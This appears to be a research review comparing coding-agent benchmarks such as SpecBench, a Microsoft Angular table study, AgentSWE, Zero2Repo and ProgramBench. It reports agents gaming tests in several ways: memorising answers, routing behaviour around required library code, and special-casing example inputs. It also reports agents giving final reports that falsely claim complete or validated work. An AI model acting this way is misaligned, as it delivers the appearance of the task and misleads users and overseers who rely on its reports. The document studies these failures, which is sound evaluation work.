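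In one SpecBench experiment, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the runnable set and left the hidden set unchanged. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, or by roughly three hidden tests. The agent could evidently have built a more coherent database before, but did so only when the runnable tests required it. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some combinations are hard to get right. *CodeWalk* (2026), which builds coding tasks by chaining small problems together, also suggests this, because success fell more with the length of the chain than failures on the separate problems could explain.

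Weaker models' larger gaps are also consistent with a lack of ability, but they don't rule out gaming, because a model that can't solve a problem has more reason to look for a way around it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) looked directly for cheating on programming puzzles and found that the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less.

### Attempts to separate the two

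In November 2026, Kezendirane replied directly to SpecBench in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), objecting that the benchmark counts the whole gap as hacking even though SpecBench reports that most of it comes from unintended failures. To show the difference between the two, Kezendirane built a small clerical task in which an agent checks orders against delivery records. The visible score is the share of listed orders that the agent has marked complete.

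Three scripted agents each get three of six orders right and finish with a visible score of 100%:

- An honest agent works through all six orders, makes mistakes in three, and marks all six complete.
- A second agent handles three orders and marks the other three complete without touching them.
- A third handles three orders and deletes the rest from the list.

All three have a gap of 50 points. Kezendirane distinguishes them by undoing the suspected trick and recalculating the score. Removing the marks from the untouched orders, or restoring the deleted orders to the list, lowers the visible score to 50%. The honest agent has no trick to undo, so its score stays at 100%.

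The same check would work on the clearest SpecBench cases. The memorised compiler would pass almost no tests without its table, while the SQL database has no trick to remove because its separate pieces do what their tests check. Many programs would fall between these two, such as a compiler with a few special cases for particular test programs, and someone would have to decide which lines count as the trick.

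Kezendirane also ran the clerical task 60 times with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. In 29 runs the agent failed honestly and still had a positive gap, and in 14 it tried one of the two tricks. Treating every gap as an exploit would have been wrong in most cases. This model could rarely do even a clean version of the task, so honest failures were bound to be common, and the proportions are weak evidence about stronger agents on SpecBench. The labels also record only what an agent did, so they can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

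Results were similar with stronger models on much smaller programs. Gabor and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI 145 clearly stated puzzles each and held back some of the tests. Their percentages work out to nine solutions that passed all the runnable tests but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers judged four of these to be legitimate attempts, two to be cheating, and three to be rough shortcuts that did not solve the general problem. Three more such shortcuts, all from Claude Code, passed every test, including the hidden ones.

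A large gap is weaker evidence of cheating on SpecBench than in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026). *BAITBENCH* planted optional shortcuts in data-analysis tasks and had language models judge which runs had exploited them. About 70% of the runs judged honest still did slightly worse on hidden data. On tasks scored by accuracy, the median gap was half a percentage point for runs judged honest and 25 points for the others. The verdicts matched the gaps partly because the judges had seen the hidden scores. The match also depends on honest work scoring almost as well on the hidden data, but on SpecBench, features that don't fit together can produce a gap of 65 points with no cheating.

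Changing the agent's instructions would be another way to test for gaming, because a rule against cheating can't help a model that lacks the ability to do the work. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tried this on projects that needed software the agent had no way to obtain, so any run that passed the tests must have relied on a made-up replacement. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna passed in all 16 runs. When the instructions explicitly banned replacements and told the agent to stop and report the problem, it passed in none, so it was clearly able to avoid making replacements in the earlier runs too. A similar ban on SpecBench might eliminate memorised answers but leave the isolated database features unchanged.

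There seems to be no published rerun of SpecBench with the models of late 2026, so its figures describe agents that are several releases old. Newer benchmarks count observed cheating directly. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11% and was still the most honest model, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A model that never cheats on either benchmark could still write a database in which GROUP BY fails on the columns produced by a JOIN.

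## Microsoft's table-component study: the same task with and without tests to run

Every SpecBench task gives agents at least some tests to run. In June 2026, Ma and colleagues at Microsoft published *Building to the Test*, a smaller experiment in which two agents built the same software with and without runnable tests.

The software is the data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components for products such as Teams. Users can sort the table by clicking a column heading, select rows with checkboxes and resize columns by dragging their edges. The original has about 5,800 lines of code for React, a framework for building web pages. The agents had to produce an equivalent library for Angular, a competing framework, that other programmers could use in their own applications.

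### A working program and a task file

The React code served as the specification of behaviour. A written description of a table would leave many small questions open, such as what happens when someone clicks the same heading three times. An agent can find the answer in the React code (the column goes back to ascending order). The instructions also made the React version the authority wherever the text was ambiguous. Almost any difference a user could notice is therefore a missed requirement, which leaves very little room for gap-filling about behaviour.

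A task file specified how to organise the Angular library, because the React code couldn't determine this. It named each component with its properties and events, and listed eight features, such as sorting and keyboard navigation, with the kind of Angular code each one needed. Sorting and selection had to be services, shared objects that keep track of information such as which rows the user has selected. The file called for reusable building blocks and explicitly ruled out "monolithic demos".

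A table has no behaviour until a web page displays it, so the 222 tests use a browser to interact with a demo page. Each test checks one behaviour, for example that a checkbox appears when the mouse is over a row. The React original passes all of them.

### Three sets of instructions

Both agents used GitHub's Copilot CLI, a harness that runs in a terminal. One ran Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task three times in each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

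- **No tests.** The agent checks its work however it likes, and the researchers run the 222 tests afterwards.
- **Tests with a warning.** The agent can run all 222 tests as often as it likes. It sees their names and results but can't read their code. The instructions tell it to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests without the warning.** The agent has the same tests. The instructions tell it to fix whatever fails, and to stop when the tests pass and it has covered what the task requires.

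All 18 runs used the same task file. Every run ended because the agent decided it was finished, so no low score came from a run that hit a time limit.

### Checking whether the library does the work

An agent given tests has to build the demo page before it can run them. The page can call the library's sorting service or contain its own sorting code. The tests pass either way, but they show that the library works only if the page calls the library's service.

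Ma and colleagues therefore audited four parts of each product: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part, they looked for library code that stores and changes the relevant information, and then for any place where the demo page calls that code. There were three possible verdicts:

- **Library used.** The demo page relies on the library for this part.
- **Library present but unused.** The library has working-looking code for this part, but the demo page has its own copy and never calls the library.
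- **Library part absent.** The library has no code for this part, or only draws what the user sees. In one run it drew the handle for resizing a column and reported how far the user had dragged it, but only the demo page kept track of the column's width.

They then checked these verdicts by disabling library code. For example, they replaced the function that changes a column's width with one that does nothing, then reran the 29 resizing tests. The number of passes fell from 29 to 17 in a Claude run that used its library, but stayed at 29 in a GPT run that didn't. Disabling the code left the number of passes unchanged for all 12 parts judged "unused" and reduced it for all three "used" parts that they tested.

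### Better scores and bypassed libraries

The table lists each agent's three runs in order. "Bypassed or absent" is the number of the four audited parts that the demo page did not use or the library lacked.

| Condition | Claude: tests passed | Claude: bypassed or absent | GPT: tests passed | GPT: bypassed or absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
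| Tests with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the study's tests to run, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 67% and 85% of those tests. The agents wrote their own unit tests, but these didn't test the table in a browser as a user would use it. An agent considered a fuller browser test in only one of the six runs. It decided that its unit tests covered the logic, and its library failed 33 of the 222 tests.

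Agents' own tests were also a poor guide in *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop features over several stages. The agents' final tests passed in 74% of stages, but only 53% of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50% of all stages that did.

With tests to run, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In seven of those 11, at least one part of the library was unused or absent. Across all 12 runs, 12 of the 48 audited parts were unused and eight were absent. Claude satisfied both the tests and the task file in four runs, so it was possible to do both.

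The eight absent parts are missed requirements, because the task file asked for that code. The 12 unused parts are harder to classify, because the code exists and the task file never says that a demo page must call it. The code may work, but the researchers didn't connect it to a test page to find out. A customer would get a sorting service that no browser test has exercised, along with a test report that appears to show that it works.

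All three Claude runs that had no tests to run included unit tests and a package manifest, the file that prepares an Angular library for publication. None of the six Claude runs that had tests to run included either, not even the four that used their libraries. The task file asked for a "production-grade" library without naming these items, so leaving them out is closer to gap-filling than to a missed requirement.

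In the runs with tests, GPT-5.5 bypassed or omitted 16 of its 24 parts, and Claude four of its 24. Those parts came from five of GPT-5.5's six runs and two of Claude's six. If the agents were equally likely to do this in a run, chance would produce a split between runs at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the study is weak evidence that they differ.

Results also varied by part. Keyboard navigation stayed in the library in 10 of the 11 runs that built a demo page. This may be because the task file asked for it as a directive, a piece of Angular code that a programmer attaches directly to an element on the page, while a service takes more work to connect.

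The exception among the runs with tests is GPT's third run with the warning. The agent opened the test tool's help text once, never ran a test, and finished in about nine minutes. It delivered a library with no demo page. The library passed 161 tests, a typical score for a run without tests. Ma and colleagues conclude that the problem begins when an agent uses the tests, not when it merely has access to them. This is plausible, but it rests on one run, and without a demo page the product had nothing that could bypass the library.

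### How much of the contrast comes from the method

The same objection applies to all six runs without tests. Those products had no demo page, so the researchers built one for each and connected it to the agent's library. This made the verdict "present but unused" impossible, so the zeros in the first row are partly due to the method.

Counting only absent parts gives a fairer comparison. Eight of the 44 parts were absent in runs where the agent built a demo page, and officially none of the 24 were absent in runs without tests. One of those 24 is doubtful, because Claude's first library had no code for arrow-key navigation and the researchers' page supplied the behaviour. The difference is still in the same direction, but it is much smaller than 20 against zero.

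The hand-built pages also make the scores without tests a little uncertain. One GPT library's score fell from 170 to 148 after the researchers noticed that their page was supplying navigation behaviour the library lacked. They estimated the remaining error at one to eight behaviours per run, far too little to explain the gap between these scores and 221.

The instructions differed in more than the tests and the warning. Agents with tests also received the official React demo pages, which could have drawn their attention towards building a demo. The instructions without the warning also left out a reminder to keep state in services, the code that the audit checks for. All eight absent parts come from the condition without the warning, so the missing reminder could explain them as much as the missing warning could, although the task file still asked for services.

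Claude also worked longer with tests, taking 65 to 221 minutes compared with 17 to 27 without them, and ran the tests between 35 and 114 times. Some of the improvement in its scores may come from the extra time.

The study covers one component and one harness, and it presents its results as evidence that the behaviour exists, without establishing how often it occurs. The behaviour also depends on the agent being allowed to build the page that the tests use. More behavioural tests, which expose many failures in SpecBench, wouldn't help here, because the agent's own page could pass them too. A test page supplied by the evaluators that imports the library would catch the problem. The specification would then have to define the names and arguments of the services, much as Zero2Repo's interface contract does.

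It is unclear whether the agents knowingly replaced the library requirement. In one run GPT wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and then delivered no library code for selection, sorting or resizing. That comes close to knowingly replacing the requirement. But Claude wrote about finding "the minimum implementation needed" in a run where its page used the library for all four parts, so remarks like these don't predict whether an agent will use the library. None of the published quotations shows an agent considering the requirement and deciding against it.

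### What the agents said they had delivered

At the end of each run, the agent reports to the user. Three of GPT's reports, all from runs without the warning, go from technically correct to badly misleading:

- In the first run, GPT listed "selection/sort/sizing services" among the things it had built. The services did exist, but nothing used them. GPT also reported 222 passing tests, which a reader would naturally take as evidence that the services worked.
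- In the third run, it said it had implemented the component library. The library file has 727 lines that draw the table, and no code that keeps track of selection, sorting or column widths.
- In the second run, it listed "standalone table primitives" along with sorting, selection and resizing. The product is a single application file of 1,758 lines, with no library directory. "Standalone" also has a technical meaning in Angular that components in one file could satisfy, so the phrase may be true in that narrow sense. Someone who had asked for a reusable library would still expect to find one.

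In the second and third runs, GPT also reported 222 passes where the researchers counted 221. One unreliable test could explain that.

These reports would be easy to believe because most of their claims are true. The table works, the project builds and the tests pass. To check the claim about the library, someone has to open the code and trace what the demo page calls.

### Agents that build agents

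*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026), a larger benchmark, found similar problems when coding agents were asked to build a different kind of product, other agents. In ten of its 25 tasks, the coding agent must build a complete new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In another ten, it must add new capabilities to an existing agent such as OpenHands. In the remaining five, it must raise the score of an agent that already works.

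In the first two groups, the coding agent receives four requirements documents and two example cases. It can submit its work several times and get feedback on the examples. The finished product runs on six hidden cases, which also cover stated requirements that the examples leave out. A product that crashes, runs out of time or produces no readable output scores zero on that case. Otherwise, a language model grades the result from 0 to 100 against a rubric based on the requirements. Serious violations limit the maximum score. For instance, a translated PDF can score at most 75 if the required reading viewer and the links between original and translated paragraphs are missing.

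Scores were low. In the main comparison of five models in the Codex harness, the best averages were 19.1 for new agents and 31.6 for added capabilities. Eleven attempts at building a new agent ended with scores of at least 90 on the example cases, but the resulting agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

One of them was a database agent written by Qwen3.6, a small open model. It recognised the two examples by phrases in their text and ran queries made specifically for them. On five of the six hidden cases it stopped after a hundredth of a second because it didn't recognise the request.

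Wang and colleagues use the term "hollow runtimes" for code that looks complete but doesn't do the work. The term covers two rather different problems. Among the new agents, 157 of 270 recorded runs on hidden cases (58%) scored zero automatically, nearly all because the product stopped with an error or ran out of time. A user would notice that at once, but a code reviewer might not. When a language model graded the source code without running it, products that later scored zero received almost the same marks as the rest, 44.2 against 45.8. (This comparison leaves out Qwen3.6, which was lowest on both measures.)

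The added capabilities are closer to the unused Angular libraries. Of 50 attempts, 33 delivered something, and 28 of those omitted at least one new capability, never called it or only partly carried it out. One product had to fill five categories of output but left four empty on every hidden case and reported the job as complete. In another, the new code made 53 calls to the rest of the product, which rejected all of them.

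The 17 attempts that delivered nothing are a separate outcome, because their scores of zero don't show which requirements the agent would have met. Qwen3.6 made ten of them, typically stopping right after it announced a plan. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made six, and in most of those it worked until its budget ran out.

Many of the missed requirements in AgentSWE look like failures of ability. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten attempts to add capabilities, the feedback named a violation that remained on the hidden cases, and the agent had usually used all five of its submissions. Wang and colleagues also tried telling a builder to invent extra cases and run its product on them, which is roughly what the Angular agents without tests had failed to do. The average rose from 39 to 49 on PDF translation, which is within the variation between runs, and hardly changed on a slide-making task.

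Individual scores are unreliable because each score in the main comparison comes from a single build. In three runs of one task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The graders were language models from the same families as some of the models they graded. The study included no Claude model, so it doesn't show how the other agent in the Microsoft experiment would have done.

### How often "done" is false

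Wang and colleagues compared each coding agent's final report with the agent's own records. They counted a report as false only if those records contradicted it, so a product's later failure on hidden cases didn't by itself make the agent's report false.

| Final reports | New agents | Improving a score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports written | 42 | 19 |
| Claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Contradicted by the record | 6 | 3 |
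| Admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |

Nine of the 40 claims of completion were therefore false by this strict standard. None of the 21 reports of a shortfall was contradicted. In one of the false claims, Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and validated and that every citation resolved. In the feedback from one round earlier, both example cases had scored 5 out of 100 and no citations had matched.

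In 13 of the 33 deliveries with added capabilities, the product also reported outcomes that its own logs or files contradicted. One reported that it had applied a change exactly once when it had not applied it at all. A different model runs inside these products, so these false reports are not statements by the coding agent that built them.

False reports are also common in ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a session in which a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item. The agent said all ten items were complete, but the developer then hit an error because a database column didn't exist.

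Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. That figure includes minor errors such as a wrong count. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, the largest group (110) overstated how complete the work was.

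Many of these false claims can be caught from the record of the agent's work. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for false claims, it found 60% of them. With a checklist based on the common types, it found 87%. In one case, it caught only with the checklist that a list described as having "infinite scroll" had a "Load more" button instead.

Newer models make similar false claims on simpler work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. In 68% of runs the agent read nothing from at least one file. In 53% of those incomplete runs it claimed a full review, and in another 28% it didn't mention the unread files. The last two percentages cover only incomplete runs, so they aren't comparable with the nine false reports out of 40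 in AgentSWE. Reviewing files also differs from building from a specification, but a false claim about it is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding, because the agent's context shows which files it has read.

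## Zero2Repo: complete repositories from a requirements document and hidden tests

Zero2Repo, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, gives the agent a specification, an empty folder and two hours to deliver a repository. A repository is a complete software project with its source code, configuration and any compiled files. The agent has no tests to run, and the task counts as solved only if the project passes every hidden test.

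### From an empty folder to a verdict

The specification consists of a requirements document and an interface contract. The agent chooses the architecture and can write and run as many of its own tests as it likes.

To submit, the agent must create a file with one prescribed line at a given path. The instructions warn that ending the session does not count as submitting. If the file is missing, the hidden tests never run and the score is zero.

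After a valid submission, a grading program copies the folder into a fresh environment with no network connection, adds the hidden tests and runs them. It does not install or compile anything, so the tests fail if the task requires a compiled program and the agent leaves only source code.

Yang and colleagues also made it hard for agents to copy the original software, as some did on Commit0. They blocked code-hosting sites, stopped the package manager from installing the original library, and scanned each submission for code that imports it.

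### One requirement from text to test

The first task is a parser for TOML, a format for configuration files. By default, the parser turns the value in `a = 1` into a Python integer and the value in `b = 1.0` into a float, Python's ordinary type for numbers with a decimal point. Floats are stored in binary, so 0.1 becomes a number slightly larger than 0.1. A program that handles money may need the exact decimal.

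One requirement therefore lets the caller supply a converter, a function that receives the text of each such number and returns whatever value the caller wants. In the requirements document's example above, a converter for exact decimals turns `b` into a decimal and leaves `a` as an integer. The interface contract adds the exact form of the call, `loads(s, *, parse_float=float)`, which makes the converter optional and requires the caller to pass it by name.

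The hidden tests supply Python's `Decimal` type as the converter, parse 0.1 and check that the result is exactly 0.1. A parser that reads 0.1 as a float before passing it to the converter fails, because the decimal comes out as roughly 0.1000000000000000055. The tests also check that integers bypass the converter, so a parser that sends every number through it fails too.

The same requirement contains a rule that is easier to miss. If the converter returns a list or a dictionary, the parser must raise a `ValueError`, but not a `TOMLDecodeError`, which is reserved for invalid TOML. `TOMLDecodeError` is a type of `ValueError`, so a parser that raises it by mistake would still pass a test that checks only for a `ValueError`, and the test must also rule out `TOMLDecodeError`.

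The specification settles all of these points, so an agent that gets one wrong has missed a stated requirement. Four of the 18 agents tested failed the TOML task, two of them by a single test out of 302. The published results don't show which test each of those two failed.

### Real projects and deliberately broken copies

Each of the 17 tasks comes from an existing open-source project. Nine are in Python, two each in TypeScript, Go and C, and one each in C++ and Zig. Yang and colleagues renamed the projects. The language toolkit NLTK became "Lingora", and the command-line library Click became "Optlyn".

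A model may recognise a project anyway. Yang and colleagues deliberately took the first 11 tasks from well-known projects that were probably in the models' training data. Agents succeeded in 100 of 198 attempts at those tasks and 34 of 108 attempts at the other six. Memorisation may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also vary in difficulty. Only two of the 18 agents solved the task based on Click, one of the best-known libraries in the set.

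Language models draft the specification and the tests from the original project's code, documentation and tests. Yang and colleagues then check the tests in two directions:

- **A correct program must pass.** They adapt the original project to the new names and run it as the reference implementation. This exposes tests that demand the impossible.
- **Broken programs must fail.** They insert defects into a working program, or replace it with an empty folder, a hollow project or a forbidden shortcut. This exposes tests that are too weak. For the TOML parser, a suitable defect would be to send integers through the converter.

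Neither check catches a test that requires something not in the specification. To find such tests, Yang and colleagues use model review, followed by one to two hours of human inspection per task.

Ten of the first 11 tasks needed more than one round of validation. In one case, the tests accepted a program that broke a stated rule against input and output. In another, no test enforced a rule about status codes. Some stated requirements may still lack a proper test, because broken copies reveal only the weaknesses someone thought to check for.

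### Nearly complete work and runs without a verdict

Yang and colleagues tested 18 model-harness pairs, counting one run per task. GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 15 of the 17 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode solved 14. The weakest pairs, Step 5 Preview and Seed 2.1 Turbo in OpenCode, solved one each. Cost did not reliably predict success. The leading pair cost about $81 for all its runs and the runner-up $196, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved seven tasks for $3.36.

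The 306 runs ended as follows:

| Outcome | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Passed every hidden test | 134 |
| Submitted, but failed at least one hidden test | 121 |
| Reached the two-hour limit | 28 |
| Ended without submitting | 19 |
| Stopped at a token limit while reasoning | 3 |
| Hidden tests interrupted | 1 |

Most of the 121 judged failures came close to passing. The program passed at least 90% of the hidden tests in 95 of them, at least 95% in 80, and at least 99% in 23. It passed less than half of the tests in only three.

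One missed rule can therefore make an agent fail the whole task. Opus 5.5 in OpenCode built a tool that detects certain patterns in prose and a program that reads and writes YAML, another configuration format. The first passed 387 of 388 tests and the second passed 505 of 507, but both scored zero. The pⁿ formula illustrates this pattern, and *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) found it in web applications too. The three strongest models there passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds.

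Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex also scored 505 of 507 on the YAML task. If all three runs failed the same two tests, the cause may be a rule that strong agents tend to get wrong or that the specification explains poorly. Three other runs passed all 507, so current agents can complete the task, though they may have relied partly on memory of the original library.

The navigation filter, which no agent solved, is a more doubtful case. The best attempt passed 316 of 320 tests. The reference implementation passes them all, but without knowing which four the agent failed, we can't rule out that some of them depend on something the specification leaves out.

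Yang and colleagues don't identify what caused individual tests to fail, though they plan to do so for the next release. The results therefore don't show how many of the 121 failures, if any, involved improvisation.

The 51 runs without a full verdict all came from eight of the 18 pairs, and 33 of them came from Step 5 Preview, Qwen3.8 Max and Hy4 Preview. The pairs at the top of the table submitted every time.

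Qwen3.8 Max and GPT-6 Sol, both in OpenCode, each solved six of the 17 tasks but failed the others for different reasons. Every program Qwen submitted passed all its tests, but it reached the time limit in ten runs and never submitted in another. GPT-6 Sol submitted all 17 programs, and 11 did not pass all their tests. It used about 18 minutes per task, so a longer limit would not have helped. More time might have helped Qwen, although the tasks it finished were mostly ones that other agents found easy.

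### NL2Repo-Bench: agents that stop too soon

Two earlier benchmarks classify failures, which Zero2Repo does not. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Ding, Long and colleagues (2025) asked agents to rebuild 104 Python libraries from written specifications. Annotators wrote each specification by working backwards from the library's code, and the specifications averaged 18,800 tokens. The agent started with an empty folder and saw no tests. Unlike in Zero2Repo, the specification laid out the directory structure, and the score was the average pass rate on the library's original tests.

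The best result in December 2025 was 40.2%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, which passed every test for three libraries. No model did this for more than five. *From Repositories to Training Environments*, published in November 2026, lists higher scores on the same benchmark, with 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the 2025 failures were unfinished projects, which Ding and colleagues divided into two kinds. A "non-finish" is a run in which the agent never declares the task complete. GPT-5 did this in 84.5% of tasks, often because it stopped to ask whether to continue and nobody was there to answer. An "early termination" is a run in which the agent declares the task complete after fewer than 100 turns, where a turn is one step of interaction with its tools. Qwen3-Thinking terminated early in 49.0% of tasks and had non-finishes in another 46.2%.

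Ding and colleagues interpret early termination as overconfidence. A turn count is weak evidence for that, since a small library may need fewer than 100 turns. The non-finish rate is more informative, and it varied widely, with Claude Sonnet 4 at only 1.9%.

An unfinished run could still earn points on NL2Repo-Bench. GPT-5 declared only 15.5% of tasks complete but scored 21.7% overall, so some of its score must have come from the other tasks. Zero2Repo gives no points to a run that stops to ask a question and never submits.

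Ding and colleagues highlight two groups of errors in the delivered code. Python could not load some projects because files were missing or badly connected. Other projects had functions whose names or arguments differed from those used in the tests. These mismatches should mostly be missed requirements, because the specifications were supposed to describe every function that the tests use. Ding and colleagues give no counts for either group.

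Zero2Repo does, however, include an experiment that helps separate not knowing what to build from failing to build it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could see all the tests, as agents can in Commit0, its pass rate rose from 40.2% to 59.4% and the number of fully passed libraries rose from 3 to 18. Some of that gain probably came from using the tests to find bugs. The remaining 40% of tests failed even though the agent could look up exactly what they required, so misunderstanding the specification can't have been the main obstacle there.

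Another possible cause is that agents lose track of requirements. In *RepoZero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce existing repositories, agents sometimes failed even the example tests included in their instructions. *RepoZero* attributes this mainly to agents forgetting requirements as a run grows longer. But an agent that remembered the example tests and couldn't get its code to pass would also fail them, so the failures alone don't establish forgetting.

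### ProjDevBench: wrong answers, slow programs and broken rules

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 programming projects, mostly in C++, from a website that automatically grades university coursework. Some projects start from partial code and others from nothing. They include a bookshop system, a train-ticket system and interpreters for small programming languages.

Each project allowed between 2 and 18 submissions. The agent received the grader's verdict after each one, and its best attempt counted. Tests determined 80% of the score, and a code review by scripts and a language model determined the other 20%. GPT-5 in Codex had the best overall score, 77.9 out of 100.

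Lu and colleagues report the verdicts on 1,768 submissions:

| Verdict | Share of submissions |
| --- | --- |
| Accepted | 27.4% |
| Wrong answer | 41.9% |
| Too slow | 13.9% |
| Crashed | 7.0% |
| Did not compile | 4.5% |
| Leaked memory | 3.5% |
| Used too much memory | 1.4% |
| Other | 0.5% |

The table counts every failed attempt, so the 27.4% is not the share of projects that agents completed. An agent that fails four times and then succeeds adds four failures to the table, even though it delivered a working project.

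A verdict of "wrong answer" covers several kinds of missed requirement. In the train-ticket project, every agent built user accounts and train searches but left out seat management. In the bookshop project, agents matched parts of words where the task called for exact keywords, so a search for "math" also found "mathematics". The first failure is an omission, while the second could be a misreading or careless coding.

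Other programs worked correctly but exceeded a stated limit. In a project that ranks teams in a programming contest, the agents' programs re-sorted all the teams after every update, which took too long. In a file-storage project with a 6 MiB memory limit, one agent's program kept its data in memory instead of on disk and used 8.2 MiB.

The code review found violations that the tests could not detect. Agents used forbidden parts of the C++ standard library, edited files they had been told to leave alone, and gave the finished program the wrong name. Some saved their work locally but never uploaded it to the required repository. The language model agreed with human reviewers about 85% of the time on whether a submission broke a rule.

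Lu and colleagues conclude that agents treat such rules as less important than working code. If so, some of these violations are improvisation, but the paper includes no records of the agents' reasoning to confirm this.

Lu and colleagues don't count the causes behind their verdicts, so their data don't show how common omissions are compared with misreadings. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counts causes for a different kind of work, in which ten models handled chains of requests to change existing software. In about 14% of failures, the model left part of the specification unimplemented. In another 18%, it implemented the request wrongly, most often through faulty logic and otherwise by writing correct code that nothing called, much like the unused services in the Angular libraries. Omissions made up a larger share of later failures in a chain (16%) than of first failures (11%).

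*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Lv, 2026) also names incomplete implementation and missing integration as the main problems when agents work from requirements documents in large company codebases. The best agent in that study delivered everything required in 14.0% of tasks. Neither study has agents build from an empty folder, so their proportions may not apply to Zero2Repo, where agents have no existing code to integrate with.

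### The same model in different harnesses

Yang and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses each. The last column averages the pass rates they published for the 17 tasks:

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Average pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 12 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 14 | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 11 | 99.5% |
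| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 10 | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | OpenCode | 9 | 99.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 9 | 91.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenCode | 6 | 93.9% |

GPT-6 Astra solved three more tasks in Codex than in OpenCode, but its average pass rates were almost identical. Out of nearly 5,800 hidden tests across all 17 tasks, the Codex runs failed 14, in two tasks, and the OpenCode runs failed about 20, in five tasks. GPT-6 Sol also solved more tasks in Codex, but its average pass rate was higher in OpenCode because two of its Codex runs passed less than half of their tests.

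Chance could also account for much of the difference. Each figure rests on a single run per task, and GPT-6 Astra's results in the two harnesses differed on only five tasks. It succeeded on four of these in Codex and one in OpenCode. If the harness made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur in three out of eight such comparisons. Each of the four models did better in one harness than in the other, but not always in the one made by its own developer.

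On NL2Repo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39.2% and 40.2% in three harnesses, and Ding and colleagues concluded that the model matters far more than the harness. That conclusion is based on one model and on average pass rates, which barely changed for GPT-6 Astra either. ProjDevBench also awards partial credit, but GPT-5's score there ranged from 57.3 in Claude Code to 77.9 in Codex. Sonnet 4.5 scored within about two points in Claude Code and Cursor on both benchmarks, but on ProjDevBench it scored another eight points lower in Codex. The harness's effect seems to depend on the model it is paired with, although ProjDevBench also used only one run per project.

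Lv compared successive releases of one harness, using the same model and tasks throughout. Each release was revised after a diagnosis of earlier failures, and the average score rose from 59.4 to 63.0.

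## ProgramBench: rebuilding programs from documentation and a working executable

ProgramBench gives AI agents a working copy of a program in place of most of the written specification. Yang and colleagues at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released the benchmark in May 2026. Its 200 tasks come from open-source command-line programs. The smallest program has 212 lines of code, and the median is about 8,600. The largest, with up to 2.7 million lines, include the database SQLite, the audio and video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

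The agent receives the program's usage documentation and the compiled program. It can run the program any number of times, but file permissions stop it from reading the file, so it can't translate the program back into source code. It has no internet access. It must deliver source code and a build script that produce a program with "identical behavior", and it chooses the programming language and file structure.

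In most of the benchmarks described so far, an agent has to decide for itself what to do when the documentation omits a detail. In ProgramBench, it can usually find the answer by running the program, and it is instructed to do so. This leaves almost no behaviour for the agent to decide for itself, as with the React code in Microsoft's study. An agent can therefore miss a requirement by failing to check what the program does, as well as by failing to read the documentation.

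### Tests written with the source code in view

Fuzzing normally means feeding a program large numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Yang and colleagues instead had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose the inputs. The agent read the program's source code, documentation and existing tests, tried the program on varied inputs, and turned the results into tests. It also measured which lines of source code its tests ran, and wrote more tests to reach the rest.

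This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. About a fifth came from the projects' own tests. In a sample of 100 programs, the full set of tests ran 80% of the source lines on average, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests.

A test can run a line of code without checking much. Almost any program will pass a test that checks only whether the program ended normally. An automatic checker therefore flagged weak tests, such as those that accepted either of two outputs or searched the output for fewer than 15 characters of text, and the agent had to revise them. Yang and colleagues then dropped every test that a dummy program could pass or that the original program did not pass consistently.

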